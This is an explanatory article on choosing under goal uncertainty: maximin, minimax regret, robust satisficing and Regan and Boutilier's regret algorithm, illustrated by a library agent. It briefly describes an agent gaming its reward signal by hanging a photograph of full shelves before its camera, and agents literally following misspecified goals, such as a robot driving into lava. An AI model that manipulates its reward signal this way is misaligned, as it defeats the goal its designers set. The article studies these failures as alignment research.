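# Minimax regret and robust satisficing when an agent's goals have several plausible readings

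## What does it mean for an agent's goal to have several plausible readings?

Minimax regret and robust satisficing are rules for choosing without knowing how to weigh the possibilities. The best-known way to choose under uncertainty is to put a probability on each possibility and take the option with the highest average score, but sometimes nobody has probabilities worth using. A cautious chooser can then use maximin, which compares the options by their worst scores. Minimax regret compares them by how far each could fall short of the best available option, and robust satisficing compares them by the number of possibilities in which each is good enough.

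Decision theorists developed rules such as minimax regret and robust satisficing largely for uncertain facts, such as the weather or the size of a harvest. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since applied them to uncertain goals. An agent (a person or machine that acts to achieve a goal) may know quite well what its actions will do and still not know what would count as success, because several descriptions of success fit its goal about equally well.

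### A library with three readings

Suppose a town puts an artificial agent in charge of its library and tells it to look after the books. At first, the agent represents a book as a single kind of thing, an object on a shelf with words inside that people come in to read. Later it learns to distinguish the physical copies, the texts they contain, and readers' access to those texts. The distinction makes no practical difference as long as every text sits in a copy on an open shelf. Then the town buys a scanner, which makes it possible to keep the texts without the copies.

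| Option | Copies | Texts | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: scan the books and pulp them | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| S: scan the books and store them | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| L: bind the library to leave all as it is | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each row is an option. Each column is a candidate reading, or reading for short, meaning one complete interpretation of "look after the books", written as a function that scores outcomes. Pulping scores 0 under the copies reading because no copies remain. It scores 10 under the texts and access readings because every text survives and anyone with a screen can read it. Storing the scanned books keeps much of the benefit for both the copies and the digital texts, though rent on the store reduces the budget for scans and the handling wears the old bindings. Leaving everything alone scores highest of the three under the copies reading,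 but only 4, because paper on open shelves wears out anyway.

If the agent knew which reading the town meant, it would choose L if that reading was about the copies, and P if it was about either the texts or the access. Instead, the agent has a reading list, the set of readings it takes into account. Technical papers call this the feasible reward set or the uncertainty set.

The agent can make some comparisons without knowing which reading is right. An option dominates another if it scores at least as well under every reading and better under at least one. Scanning the books and then storing them in a damp cellar would do as well as S for texts and access but worse for copies, so S dominates it and the agent can discard that option. None of P, S and L dominates another. P comes first in two columns but last in the copies column, and S beats L on texts and access but loses to it on copies.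 Without the copies column, P would dominate both S and L, so the difficulty comes entirely from one reading that the agent cannot rule out.

### How a better picture of the world can break a goal

The agent's picture of the library is its world model, or ontology, which describes what exists and how it behaves. People tend to state goals in the vocabulary of some world model, and de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to the goal when the agent replaces that model. He wrote the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state in the model, higher for better states. Machine-learning researchers more often use a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. A reading of the goal can take either form.

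De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and must keep a region of space at a given temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, the function U no longer has an input. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The old goal may have no definite meaning in the new model, and the agent cannot plan until it chooses a meaning for it.

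One way round the problem is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and always tries to maximise the values arriving in a reward channel. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate. For example, a library agent that valued camera images of full shelves could satisfy its goal by hanging a photograph of full shelves in front of the camera.

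De Blanc's alternative is to translate states of the new model, O₁, into states of the old one, O₀. He builds a map φ from O₁ to O₀ and scores a new state s by U(φ(s)), so that s is worth whatever its old counterpart was worth. The map can also send a new state to a probability distribution over old ones. To find φ, he searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model. The expected sensor readings should also nearly match. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

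He tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells and wants to be at the right-hand end, but then discovers that the corridor has five. In the best result of ten runs, φ mapped the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and the second and fourth cells to the old second and third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old middle cells. The translated goal assigns 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other cell, which is the natural translation of the original goal.

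The corridor example works because the goal concerned an end, and the ends have obvious counterparts in the new model. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the same map would have given the new middle cell a score of about one half, midway between the scores for being at the goal and not being there. The library agent has the same problem. A state in which the books are pulp and the scans are safe has no clear counterpart in the old model, where a text never outlived its last copy. The agent could average, as φ does, or it could keep every translation that fits the old model about as well as any other. Each translation would then yield its own scoring function, and these functions would be the candidate readings of the goal. De Blanc did not take the second approach. He called his own method ad hoc, restricted to a certain class of models and intractable for large ones.

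A world model can be replaced in different ways. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats changes in granularity as one broad category. The library example belongs there, because three finer terms replaced one old term. In other cases, nothing replaces the old term. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives the disappearance of the ether from physics as a traditional example of what he calls model splintering, in which the concepts someone used to define a goal break down.

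Scientific knowledge alone cannot always settle how to translate a goal into new terms. The tutorial *Ontology identification*, published on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an imaginary agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four others. The agent then learns that atoms have nuclei, and that some carbon nuclei have eight neutrons, while the most common kind has six. It may know everything about the chemistry and still not know whether diamond made of the heavier carbon counts. The tutorial draws a parallel with the word "person". Someone who has only met people and rocks can use the word easily, but chimpanzees have some parts of a human mind and lack others. Knowing exactly which parts they have does not tell anyone how much to care about them. Redefining the old word in terms of the new parts therefore involves a value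 judgement, which people may make without noticing.

Doing nothing about the problem still selects a reading of the goal, usually a bad one. In the tutorial's thought experiment, the diamond agent's utility function returns 0 for any universe without fundamental carbon atoms. When the agent finds evidence for nuclear physics, it still acts, but for the sake of the tiny remaining probability that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, perhaps one containing a vast computer that simulates the nuclear physics it observes.

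### Incomplete instructions and inferred goals

A goal can also have several readings when the world model is fine but the instructions have a gap. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that must drive to a target. She expects only grass and dirt, so she rewards fast arrival and penalises grass. When the robot encounters lava, her function doesn't assign it a sensible reward, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

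Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. On a test ground without lava, a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same driving, so Alice's choice of one is no evidence against the other, and the robot should treat both as plausible. The library agent can reason the same way about an instruction that dates from before the scanner. The town had not had to choose between the copies and the texts, so its wording is weak evidence about which it would have chosen.

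An agent with no instructions may try to infer its goal from people's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each observation as a constraint on the unknown reward function. If an expert acting optimally demonstrates a policy, which is a rule saying what to do in every situation, then that policy must be optimal under the true reward function. If someone prefers one course of events to another, the true function must rank them the same way. The agent keeps every function that satisfies all the constraints, and there are often many. For example, the old librarians' decades of mending, shelving and lending are consistent with all three readings in the table. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods then pick one of the remaining functions arbitrarily and act as if it were the true one, so an agent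 that picked "texts" would pulp the library.

More observation can help. If the librarians once had to rescue books from a flood, it would be useful to know whether they saved the fine bindings or the only surviving copies of a text. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing behavior cannot by itself determine what a person wants. People are not perfectly rational, so what a person does depends on two unknowns: a reward function R and a "planner" p, the procedure, biases included, that turns R into a policy p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, such as one that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. If a librarian mends bindings, her behavior is consistent with loving books and acting sensibly, but also with hating books and always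 doing the reverse of what would please her.

Nobody believes the second story, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. Reversing both the planner and the reward function barely lengthens the description, and some absurd explanations, such as that a librarian is indifferent to everything, are simpler than the reasonable one. To rule out such explanations, the agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the person's values or rationality that it cannot deduce from observations. They compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

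The result also matters for anyone who wants to act cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about an agent with no idea which reward function applies. For any policy the agent follows, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. An agent therefore cannot guard against every conceivable reading of its goal. It needs a list of readings that somebody has already narrowed, and narrowing that list depends partly on a judgement about values.

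### No probabilities and no common unit

A list of plausible readings doesn't give the agent their probabilities, and the best option depends on them. If the three readings in the library table are equally likely, P has the highest average score. If copies has a probability of 60% and the other two readings split the rest evenly, S has the highest. If copies has 80%, L does. Each option is best under some set of probabilities, so the agent needs a basis for the ones it uses.

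Lazzati and Metelli say that they know the true reward function lies in the set but have no probability distribution over the set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do compute a distribution, by assuming that designers tend to write functions that work well in the situations they test. In their formula, however, the evidence comes only from features that the robot meets during testing. If it never meets lava there, the weight on lava drops out of the calculation, and the robot ends with the same distribution over that weight that its programmers gave it at the start. A probability for "copies" based on an instruction written before the scanner would have the same weakness.

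The agent also lacks a common unit for comparing the readings. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the copies column is multiplied by ten, so that it runs 0, 30, 40, someone who cares only for copies will make exactly the same choices as before, so observing their choices among these three options can't reveal which version is correct. But the loss from pulping rises from 4 to 40. Pulping the books instead of leaving them alone gains 6 points on the texts reading, and next to that gain a loss of 4 looks tolerable but a loss of 40 does not.

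Researchers often avoid this difficulty because of how they set up the problem. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) deals with uncertainty about the exact rewards of one user, which a computer narrows with questions of the form "is this reward at least so much?". The user can answer by comparing a sure outcome with a gamble, so all the candidate reward functions can share that user's scale. The copies, texts and access readings are different things to care about rather than three guesses at one quantity, and no user's scale comes with them. Dominance needs neither probabilities nor a common unit, because it only compares scores within a column. Most other comparisons need at least one of them.

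### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

The library agent may be uncertain about a fact, such as whether today's scans will still be legible in fifty years. It may also be uncertain about values, such as whether a legible scan of a pulped book counts as a book looked after. If it learned every relevant fact, including the state of each page a century from now, it would be certain of every number in the table but still not know which column to use.

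The distinction is a little less clear when the question is what a particular person meant. What the town council meant is a fact about the council, and the agent can ask, but it may find that the council never considered the question. *Reward splintering for AI design*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, considers cases where even people's preferences about how to extend their preferences don't give an answer. It proposes accepting that several extensions are possible, taking a conservative mix of them all, and no longer expecting to learn anything that would decide between them.

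Rules built for uncertain facts can also be applied to uncertain goals, partly because the arithmetic does not change. The usual table in decision theory has acts for rows and possible states of the world for columns. If the columns are readings of the goal instead, every rule that works on a grid of numbers still applies. Regan and Boutilier did this for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world where each action leads to new situations with given probabilities. Earlier algorithms for planning under an imprecise model of this kind had mostly used maximin and concentrated on uncertainty about those probabilities. Regan and Boutilier pointed out that an agent can learn the probabilities from data and that they are often fairly stable within a domain, whereas rewards vary from user to user, are very hard for people to quantify exactly,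 and cannot be observed directly outside a few special settings. Uncertainty about rewards is therefore likely to last longer, which makes a rule that gives a guarantee without assigning probabilities to the possible rewards more useful there.

The other attraction is that a worst-case bound holds whichever reading turns out to be right, provided the right one is on the list. But uncertainty about a goal differs from uncertainty about the world in two ways. A farmer deciding what to plant scores a wet year and a dry year with the same utility function, so a 4 means the same in both columns, and by autumn she knows which year she got. In the library table, each column uses a different utility function, so a 4 may not mean the same in each, and the agent may never find out which function it should have used.

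## How do maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing choose?

All of these rules start from the same table, and they differ in how they reduce a row of scores to one number. Write a for an option, r for a reading and r(a) for the option's score under that reading. For someone who maximizes expected value, that number is the average score, with p(r) for the probability of each reading:

E(a) = Σ p(r) · r(a)

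If each reading in the library table has probability one third, P (scan and pulp) averages 6.67, S (scan and store) 6 and L (leave all as it is) 4.33, so an agent that chooses the highest average pulps the books. Maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing do not use the probabilities p(r).

### Maximin

Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who first proposed it in 1939 and built it into a general theory over the next decade. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing only some of them. The right decision depends on the proportion of defective units, which the buyer doesn't know. The risk of each plan for testing and deciding is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of the tests, and it varies with the true proportion. If the buyer had a probability for every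 possible proportion, he could choose the plan with the lowest average risk. Wald thought that in many problems these probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. In those cases, he called it reasonable to choose the plan whose largest risk is smallest.

Wald counted losses, so he minimized a maximum. With scores, where higher is better, the same rule maximizes a minimum:

W(a) = min_r r(a)

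min_r means the smallest value over all the listed readings, and the agent chooses the option with the largest W(a). The lowest scores are 0 for P, 3 for S and 4 for L, so a maximin agent leaves the library alone.

Giocoli's (2011) history *From Wald to Savage* describes how Wald came to treat his problem as a game against Nature. The experimenter chooses a plan and Nature chooses the true state, which the experimenter can't see. Wald took the idea from John von Neumann's theory of two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He admitted that Nature hardly wishes to maximize anyone's risk, and claimed only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to behave as if it did. The argument is no stronger when readings of a goal replace states of nature, because the town council did not choose its meaning to make the agent's decision look as bad as possible.

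### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, who had worked with Wald in a wartime research group at Columbia University, published a long review of Wald's book in 1951. One of his complaints, as Giocoli recounts, was that Wald had failed to distinguish a low income from a loss. Savage defined the loss from an act, in a given state of the world, as the most that any available act would have earned in that state minus what the chosen act earned. Most later writers call this quantity regret. For readings of a goal it becomes

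Reg(a, r) = max_b r(b) − r(a)

where max_b means the largest value over all available options b. The agent finds each option's largest regret under any reading and takes the option for which that number is smallest. In the library table the best available scores are 4 for copies, 10 for texts and 10 for access. Subtracting each score from the best in its column gives the regrets:

| Option | Copies | Texts | Access | Largest regret |
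|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: scan and pulp | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| S: scan and store | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| L: leave all as it is | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The agent chooses S, which is neither the option with the highest average nor the one with the highest floor.

Minimax regret and maximin disagree here because of the copies column. Even the best option scores only 4 on copies, so no option can have a lowest score above 4. L's lowest score is 4, while P and S score less than that on copies, so a maximin agent would leave the books on the shelves even if pulping scored 1,000 on texts. Regret removes the part of a low score that no choice could have avoided. Storing the books is only 1 point worse than leaving them alone on copies, but leaving them alone is 6 points worse than pulping them on texts. Regan and Boutilier give this as the advantage of the regret rule, because a policy incurs a penalty under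 a reward function only if some other policy does better under that same function. Savage noted that his loss and Wald's are the same when the best possible income is zero in every state, which in the library table would mean that the best option scored 0 under every reading.

Savage's more damaging objection was that a chooser who guards against low income may ignore all evidence. To see how this happens in the library table, suppose a former councillor tells the agent from memory whether the town meant the copies, and he is right 95% of the time. The agent can now consider plans such as "leave the books alone if he says yes, and pulp them if he says no". If the town did mean the copies, any plan that sometimes leads to P or S will average less than 4, because the councillor will sometimes say no by mistake, whereas always choosing L never averages less than 4. The maximin agent therefore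 ignores the councillor, and would do so even if he were right 99.9% of the time.

An agent that minimizes regret does listen to the councillor. If it trusts his answer, its expected regret is at most 0.3. It reaches that maximum under the texts reading, where it wrongly forgoes 6 points one time in twenty. Without his help, the lowest maximum regret among the three options is 3. Savage concluded that Wald's version of the rule was useless for statistics, whose whole purpose is to learn from observations.

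Regan and Boutilier remark that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. Giocoli's account supports this for a person deciding alone, who Savage thought had no need of the rule because a person always has some probabilistic beliefs to act on. But Savage did defend the rule for groups. If the members hold different probabilities and nobody's have priority, minimax regret minimizes the largest sacrifice that any member must accept, as that member judges it. This defense extends quite naturally to a goal with several readings. Suppose three townspeople each hold one of the readings. If the agent chooses S, they lose 1, 2 and 3 points compared with what each would have chosen. But Savage's group disagreed about facts and shared an income, so their losses could be measured in the same unit, whereas the townspeople's readings have no common unit.

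By 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". He and others had hoped it would give statisticians who rejected Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, an almost universal rule to use instead. Choosing between three ways of running a library is a much smaller task, but his doubts about whether a single agent should use the rule apply there too.

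### What the largest regret guarantees

Suppose the option an agent has chosen has a largest regret of d. Then for every reading r on the list and every other available option b,

r(b) − r(a) ≤ d

No alternative would have done better than the chosen option a by more than d, whichever reading is right. The best option under a reading r beats a by Reg(a, r), which is at most d. For S, d is 3. If the town meant the copies, L would have been 1 point better, and if it meant the access, P would have been 3 points better.

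Regan and Boutilier state the same guarantee for policies and describe the calculation as a game. The decision maker picks a policy, then an adversary picks the reward function and rival policy that maximize the decision maker's loss. They call the adversary's choice the witness. The witness against S is the access reading with P as the rival, the witness against L is the texts reading with P, and the witness against P is the copies reading with L.

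Every option has a largest regret, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best option. The minimax-regret option has the smallest such limit. How much that matters depends on the margin, which is narrow in the library example. An agent that pulps the books can be sure of being within 4 points of the best option, and an agent that stores them can be sure of being within 3. An agent that has decided to pulp because of the average would need to care a good deal about one point to change its choice for this reason alone.

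Minimax regret also limits only how far the chosen option can fall short of the best one, so the option's score can still be low. S scores 3 under the copies reading, and a largest regret of 3 would allow even a score of 0 if no other option scored above 3. Maximin guarantees a minimum score, so an agent that chooses L will score at least 4 under every reading, though it may score 6 points less than it could have. A buyer who needs a minimum to survive might reasonably prefer maximin, and someone who must answer to people with different favorites might prefer minimax regret.

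### Robust satisficing

An agent that uses maximin or minimax regret still optimizes, though only for the worst case. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people often decide in a simpler way. They divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and look for an option that leads to a satisfactory one. A man selling his house may decide that he will be satisfied with anything over $15,000, even though he would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. If the offers arrive one at a time and he must answer each before he sees the next, it makes sense to settle on a price and accept the first offer that exceeds it.

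Simon was mostly concerned with the limits of human calculation. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked only for clearly winning positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two positions he tried. When an option has several possible outcomes, his rule requires all of them to be satisfactory. He pointed out that several options may pass this test, or none. He also allowed an outcome's payoff to be a list of numbers, for example when a group decides and each member has their own payoff. A row of the library table is such a list.

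Simon recommended settling for good enough because people can't compute the best option. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, turned this idea into a rule for severe uncertainty, which they call robust satisficing. The chooser first decides what would be good enough, then takes the option that achieves it under the widest range of possible circumstances. Schwartz and colleagues recommend this even to someone with unlimited powers of calculation, because the information needed to calculate the best option is often unavailable.

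Their main example is a seventeen-year-old choosing a college. She could rate each college on its biology program, social life, location and so on, weight each rating by how much she cares about that feature, and choose the college with the highest total. But her ratings may be wrong, and so may her weights, because people change. A robust satisficer instead asks how wrong these estimates could be before a college stopped being satisfactory, and chooses the college that tolerates the most error. The example includes uncertainty about the goal as well as the facts, because the student is also unsure what she will turn out to care about.

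The formal version of the rule is Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory, which researchers have applied to problems as varied as protecting endangered species and inspecting containers in ports. It begins with a best estimate and measures how far the truth can lie from that estimate while the outcome remains acceptable. A short list of readings has no best estimate at its center and no obvious distance between one reading and another. The natural substitute is to count the readings under which an option is good enough:

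N(a) = the number of readings r for which Reg(a, r) ≤ t

The limit t is the largest regret the agent will permit. One could set a minimum score instead, but no action would reach a score of 6, for example, under the copies reading.

With t = 3, S is good enough under all three readings, P under texts and access, and L only under copies. The agent therefore chooses S, which also passes Simon's stricter test. Minimax regret chooses S too, because the largest regret of S, 3, is smaller than that of any other option. It follows that S is good enough under every reading whenever t is at least 3. If t were 2, no option would be good enough under all three readings, and another option could be good enough under more readings than S. If t were larger than 3, several options might be good enough under every reading, and the agent would need a further reason to choose between them.

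### Choosing by lot

The agent could also leave the decision partly to chance. If it rolls a die, pulps the books on a 1 or a 2, and stores them on anything higher, it chooses P with probability 1/3 and S with probability 2/3. Statisticians routinely do something similar. Ronald Fisher advised testing crop varieties by picking the layout of the plots at random from all the layouts with a certain kind of balance, and Wald's theory covered this method.

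Someone who maximizes expected value gains nothing from the die. A lottery's average score lies between the averages of the options in it, and with equal weights on the readings this one averages 6.22, less than the 6.67 the agent would get by choosing P. According to Giocoli, Savage once counted this against the theory of personal probability, because the theory gave no reason for the deliberate randomization statisticians relied on. The die doesn't help a maximin agent in the library either, because any chance of pulping or storing the books brings the expected score on copies below 4.

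It does help an agent that minimizes regret. The lottery's expected regret under each reading is one third of P's regret plus two thirds of S's:

- copies: (4 + 2 × 1) / 3 = 2
- texts: (0 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 1.33
- access: (0 + 2 × 3) / 3 = 2

Mixing P and S can lower the largest expected regret from 3 to 2, because they do badly under different readings. No lottery over the three options does better. The average of each option's regrets on copies and access is 2 for P, 2 for S and 2.5 for L. Any mixture of the three therefore has an average expected regret of at least 2, so its expected regret on at least one of the two readings is 2 or more. The equal weights on copies and access are an example of what Wald called a least favorable prior, the set of probabilities that leaves the chooser worst off even after choosing as well as possible.

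The decision problem must therefore specify whether lotteries count as options, because minimax regret chooses the die if they do and S if they don't. Regan and Boutilier allow lotteries, since their agent may divide its choices in any situation among several actions. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) compares several versions of the rule and extends one of them to sets that include lotteries over their own options.

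The figure of 2 is an average over the possible rolls of the die. Before the roll, the agent knows that no option or lottery has an expected score more than 2 points above its own lottery's, whichever reading is right. After the roll, neither pulping nor storing the books is within 2 points of the best option under every reading. If the die shows a 1, the agent pulps the books, and if the town meant the copies, the regret is 4, which is worse than anything that could have followed from choosing S outright. If the die shows a 5, the agent stores the books, and the regret may be 3.

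The average describes what a statistician can expect over many experiments, but the agent chooses only once whether to pulp the town's one library. The averages also assume that the correct reading doesn't depend on the roll. If the council had never considered the question and decided only after seeing the empty shelves, the agent couldn't rely on the expected regret of 2.

The plan is also difficult to carry out, because the agent still faces the same table after the die has landed. If it applies the rule again, the largest regret is 4 for P, 3 for S and 2 for another roll, so the rule recommends rolling again whatever the die showed. The agent can benefit from the lottery only if it commits beforehand to acting on the result.

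Dividing the collection would avoid the problem, if the library could do it. If each total score were the sum of the scores for each book, the agent could pulp a third of the books and store the rest, which would give the same regrets of 2, 1.33 and 2 with certainty. In practice the scores may not add up this way, because renting a store may cost nearly as much for two thirds of the books as for all of them.

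## How is a minimax-regret policy computed for an agent that acts over time?

In the library, the agent chose once, from three options. An agent that acts over time chooses again at every step, and each choice affects what it can do later, so its options are whole policies. There are usually too many to list in a table. With ten situations and five actions in each, an agent has 5¹⁰ policies, nearly ten million, even without counting those that choose at random. Regan and Boutilier found a way to compute a minimax-regret policy without listing every policy.

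### Why a policy's value is linear in the reward

In a Markov decision process, each situation is called a state, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected total of its discounted rewards.

One way to work out this total is to add the rewards in the order in which they arrive. Another is to group them by what earned them. Let f(s, a) be the policy's visitation frequency, the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and an agent does nothing but mend books, its frequency for mending is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Its value is therefore 10 times the reward for mending. For any policy,

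value = Σ r(s, a) · f(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. Regan and Boutilier write this as r·f.

The frequencies f depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward r, so a different reading of the agent's goal changes only r. A policy's value is therefore linear in the reward. For example, its value under an even blend of two readings is halfway between its values under each. The value is also linear in f. The possible frequencies satisfy a set of linear equations, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there, allowing for the discount. Any frequencies that satisfy these equations belong to some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total for state s.

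The library table is a process with one state and one step, so the frequencies are just the probabilities of choosing P, S and L. Minimax regret over a set R of feasible reward functions is

min_f max_r max_g (r·g − r·f)

This is the game against an adversary described earlier, where f is the agent's policy, r is the adversary's reward function and g is the rival policy.

### Regan and Boutilier's algorithm

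Regan and Boutilier describe R by linear constraints on the rewards, for example that no reward exceeds 10, or that mending a book is worth at least as much as dusting it. These constraints enclose a region with flat faces. For any fixed policy, regret is a maximum of linear functions of r, so it is largest at a corner of this region. If R contains the three library readings (copies, texts and access) and every blend of them, the corners are the three readings, and the agent doesn't need to check the blends.

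The task is to find the policy f with the smallest number δ such that r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every corner r and every rival g. But a region can have a huge number of corners. If each of 50 rewards can lie anywhere in its own interval, the region has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than 10¹⁵. Regan and Boutilier therefore add constraints only as they need them:

1. A linear program, called the master problem, finds the policy f with the smallest δ that satisfies the constraints collected so far.
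2. A subproblem holds f fixed and searches the whole region for the reward function and rival policy that beat f by the most.
3. If this regret is no larger than δ, f is a minimax-regret policy and the algorithm stops.
4. Otherwise the new reward function and rival become another constraint, and the algorithm returns to step 1.

In the library, with lotteries allowed, this takes four rounds if it starts from P:

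| Round | Policy | δ | Worst reading and rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P (an arbitrary start) | 0 | copies, L | 4 |
| 2 | L | 0 | texts, P | 6 |
| 3 | 1/5 P, 4/5 S | 1.6 | access, P | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1/3 P, 2/3 S | 2 | access, P | 2 |

In round 2 the only constraint comes from the copies reading, so solving the master problem gives a policy of leaving the books alone. That policy could have high regret under the texts reading, so the next solution has to balance the two readings. The final policy is the lottery from the previous section.

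The master problem's δ never falls as constraints are added, and it never exceeds the true minimax regret, because the adversary there has only the moves collected so far. The subproblem gives the largest regret of the current policy, which can't be lower than the minimax regret. An agent that had to stop after round 3 would therefore know that its policy had a largest regret of 2.4 and that no policy could have a largest regret below 1.6. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap between these two bounds shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

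Most of the computing time goes to the subproblem, which isn't a linear program because it multiplies two unknowns, r and g. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, recording whether the rival takes that action in that state. Computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and they concluded that the exact method was feasible only for small processes.

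They also tried a version that needs less computation because it lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The reward function it finds is still feasible but may not be the worst one, so the algorithm may stop too early. On random processes, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

### Why planning one step at a time overstates regret

Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve a Markov decision process, works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow. Regan and Boutilier rejected a version for regret in which the adversary picks the worst reading at each step, because it gives the adversary too much power.

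Suppose the library's books come in two crates, each with the scores in the library table, and the agent deals with one and then the other. This example leaves out lotteries and discounting. If the agent pulps one crate and stores the other, its total regret is 4 + 1 = 5 under the copies reading, 2 under texts and 3 under access. The largest regret is 5, and no other plan has a smaller one. Storing both crates, for example, has a largest regret of 6, under access.

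A planner that treats each crate separately gets a different answer. Pulping a crate has a maximum regret of 4, under the copies reading, and storing one has a maximum regret of 3, under the access reading. The planner adds these maximums, which gives 7 for pulping one crate and storing the other and 6 for storing both, so it stores both. But a regret of 7 is possible only if the town cares about copies for the pulped crate and access for the stored one, and none of the listed readings combines the two.

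Maximin avoids the problem here because no option scores lower under texts or access than under copies, so an adversary who could switch readings between crates would gain nothing by switching. More generally, dynamic programming works for maximin if the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others, because the planner can then find the worst case for each state in turn.

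A reading of a goal usually links the rewards in different states, so an adversary who can choose new rewards at each step can be too strong for maximin as well as for minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, point out that the dynamic programming models for uncertain transitions between states can't be extended to imprecise rewards. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, compute maximin policies with one reward function that stays fixed for the whole process.

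Regret is harder to divide into steps, even when the rewards in different states are independent, because the loss from an action depends on how well the best rival policy could have done from the same state. That in turn depends on the rewards in all the states the rival policy would go on to visit.

For fixed rewards and transition probabilities, a policy's regret is the loss from its next action, assuming optimal play afterwards, plus its expected regret from the next state. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) uses this equation and, as a compromise, lets the adversary change the rewards and probabilities only once every n steps. With n = 1 this is the step-by-step adversary, and n = 2 would give the right answer for the two crates. For any n, the computed regret is at least as large as the true regret.

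In one of their tests, an underwater glider had to cross part of the Norwegian Sea without knowing which of 12 hourly current forecasts would apply. Larger values of n gave policies with lower regret but took longer to compute. Rigter and colleagues also claimed that n = 1 is exact when the uncertainties are independent, but they later attached a corrigendum describing an error in the original paper, so that claim is not settled.

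### Choosing which question to ask

The agent can use the same calculation to choose what to ask. In the library example, the agent's largest regret with the lottery is 2, under the copies and access readings. If the agent asks the council whether it meant the copies, either answer brings the regret to zero. If the council says yes, the agent leaves the books alone, and if it says no, the agent pulps them, which is the best option under both remaining readings. Asking whether the council meant the texts is less useful, because if the answer is no, the copies and access readings remain, and they are enough to keep the regret at 2.

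Regan and Boutilier used this idea to choose which question to ask. Each question is whether the reward for one action in one state is at least b, the midpoint between that reward's current lower and upper bounds, so either answer halves the interval. The simplest strategy asks about the widest interval. Their better strategy, the current solution heuristic, multiplies each interval's width by how often the minimax-regret policy or the adversary's rival policy takes that action in that state, then asks about the reward with the largest product. If neither policy ever earns a reward, learning more about it can't reduce the current regret.

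They tested both strategies on 20 random processes, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered from a true reward function that the program couldn't see. With the current solution heuristic, the minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions proved that it was.

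At the end of the test, the current solution heuristic had left the reward intervals at 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% when the program always asked about the widest interval. Yet the current solution heuristic reduced regret faster. It asked nothing about most state-action pairs and as many as eight questions about a few important ones.

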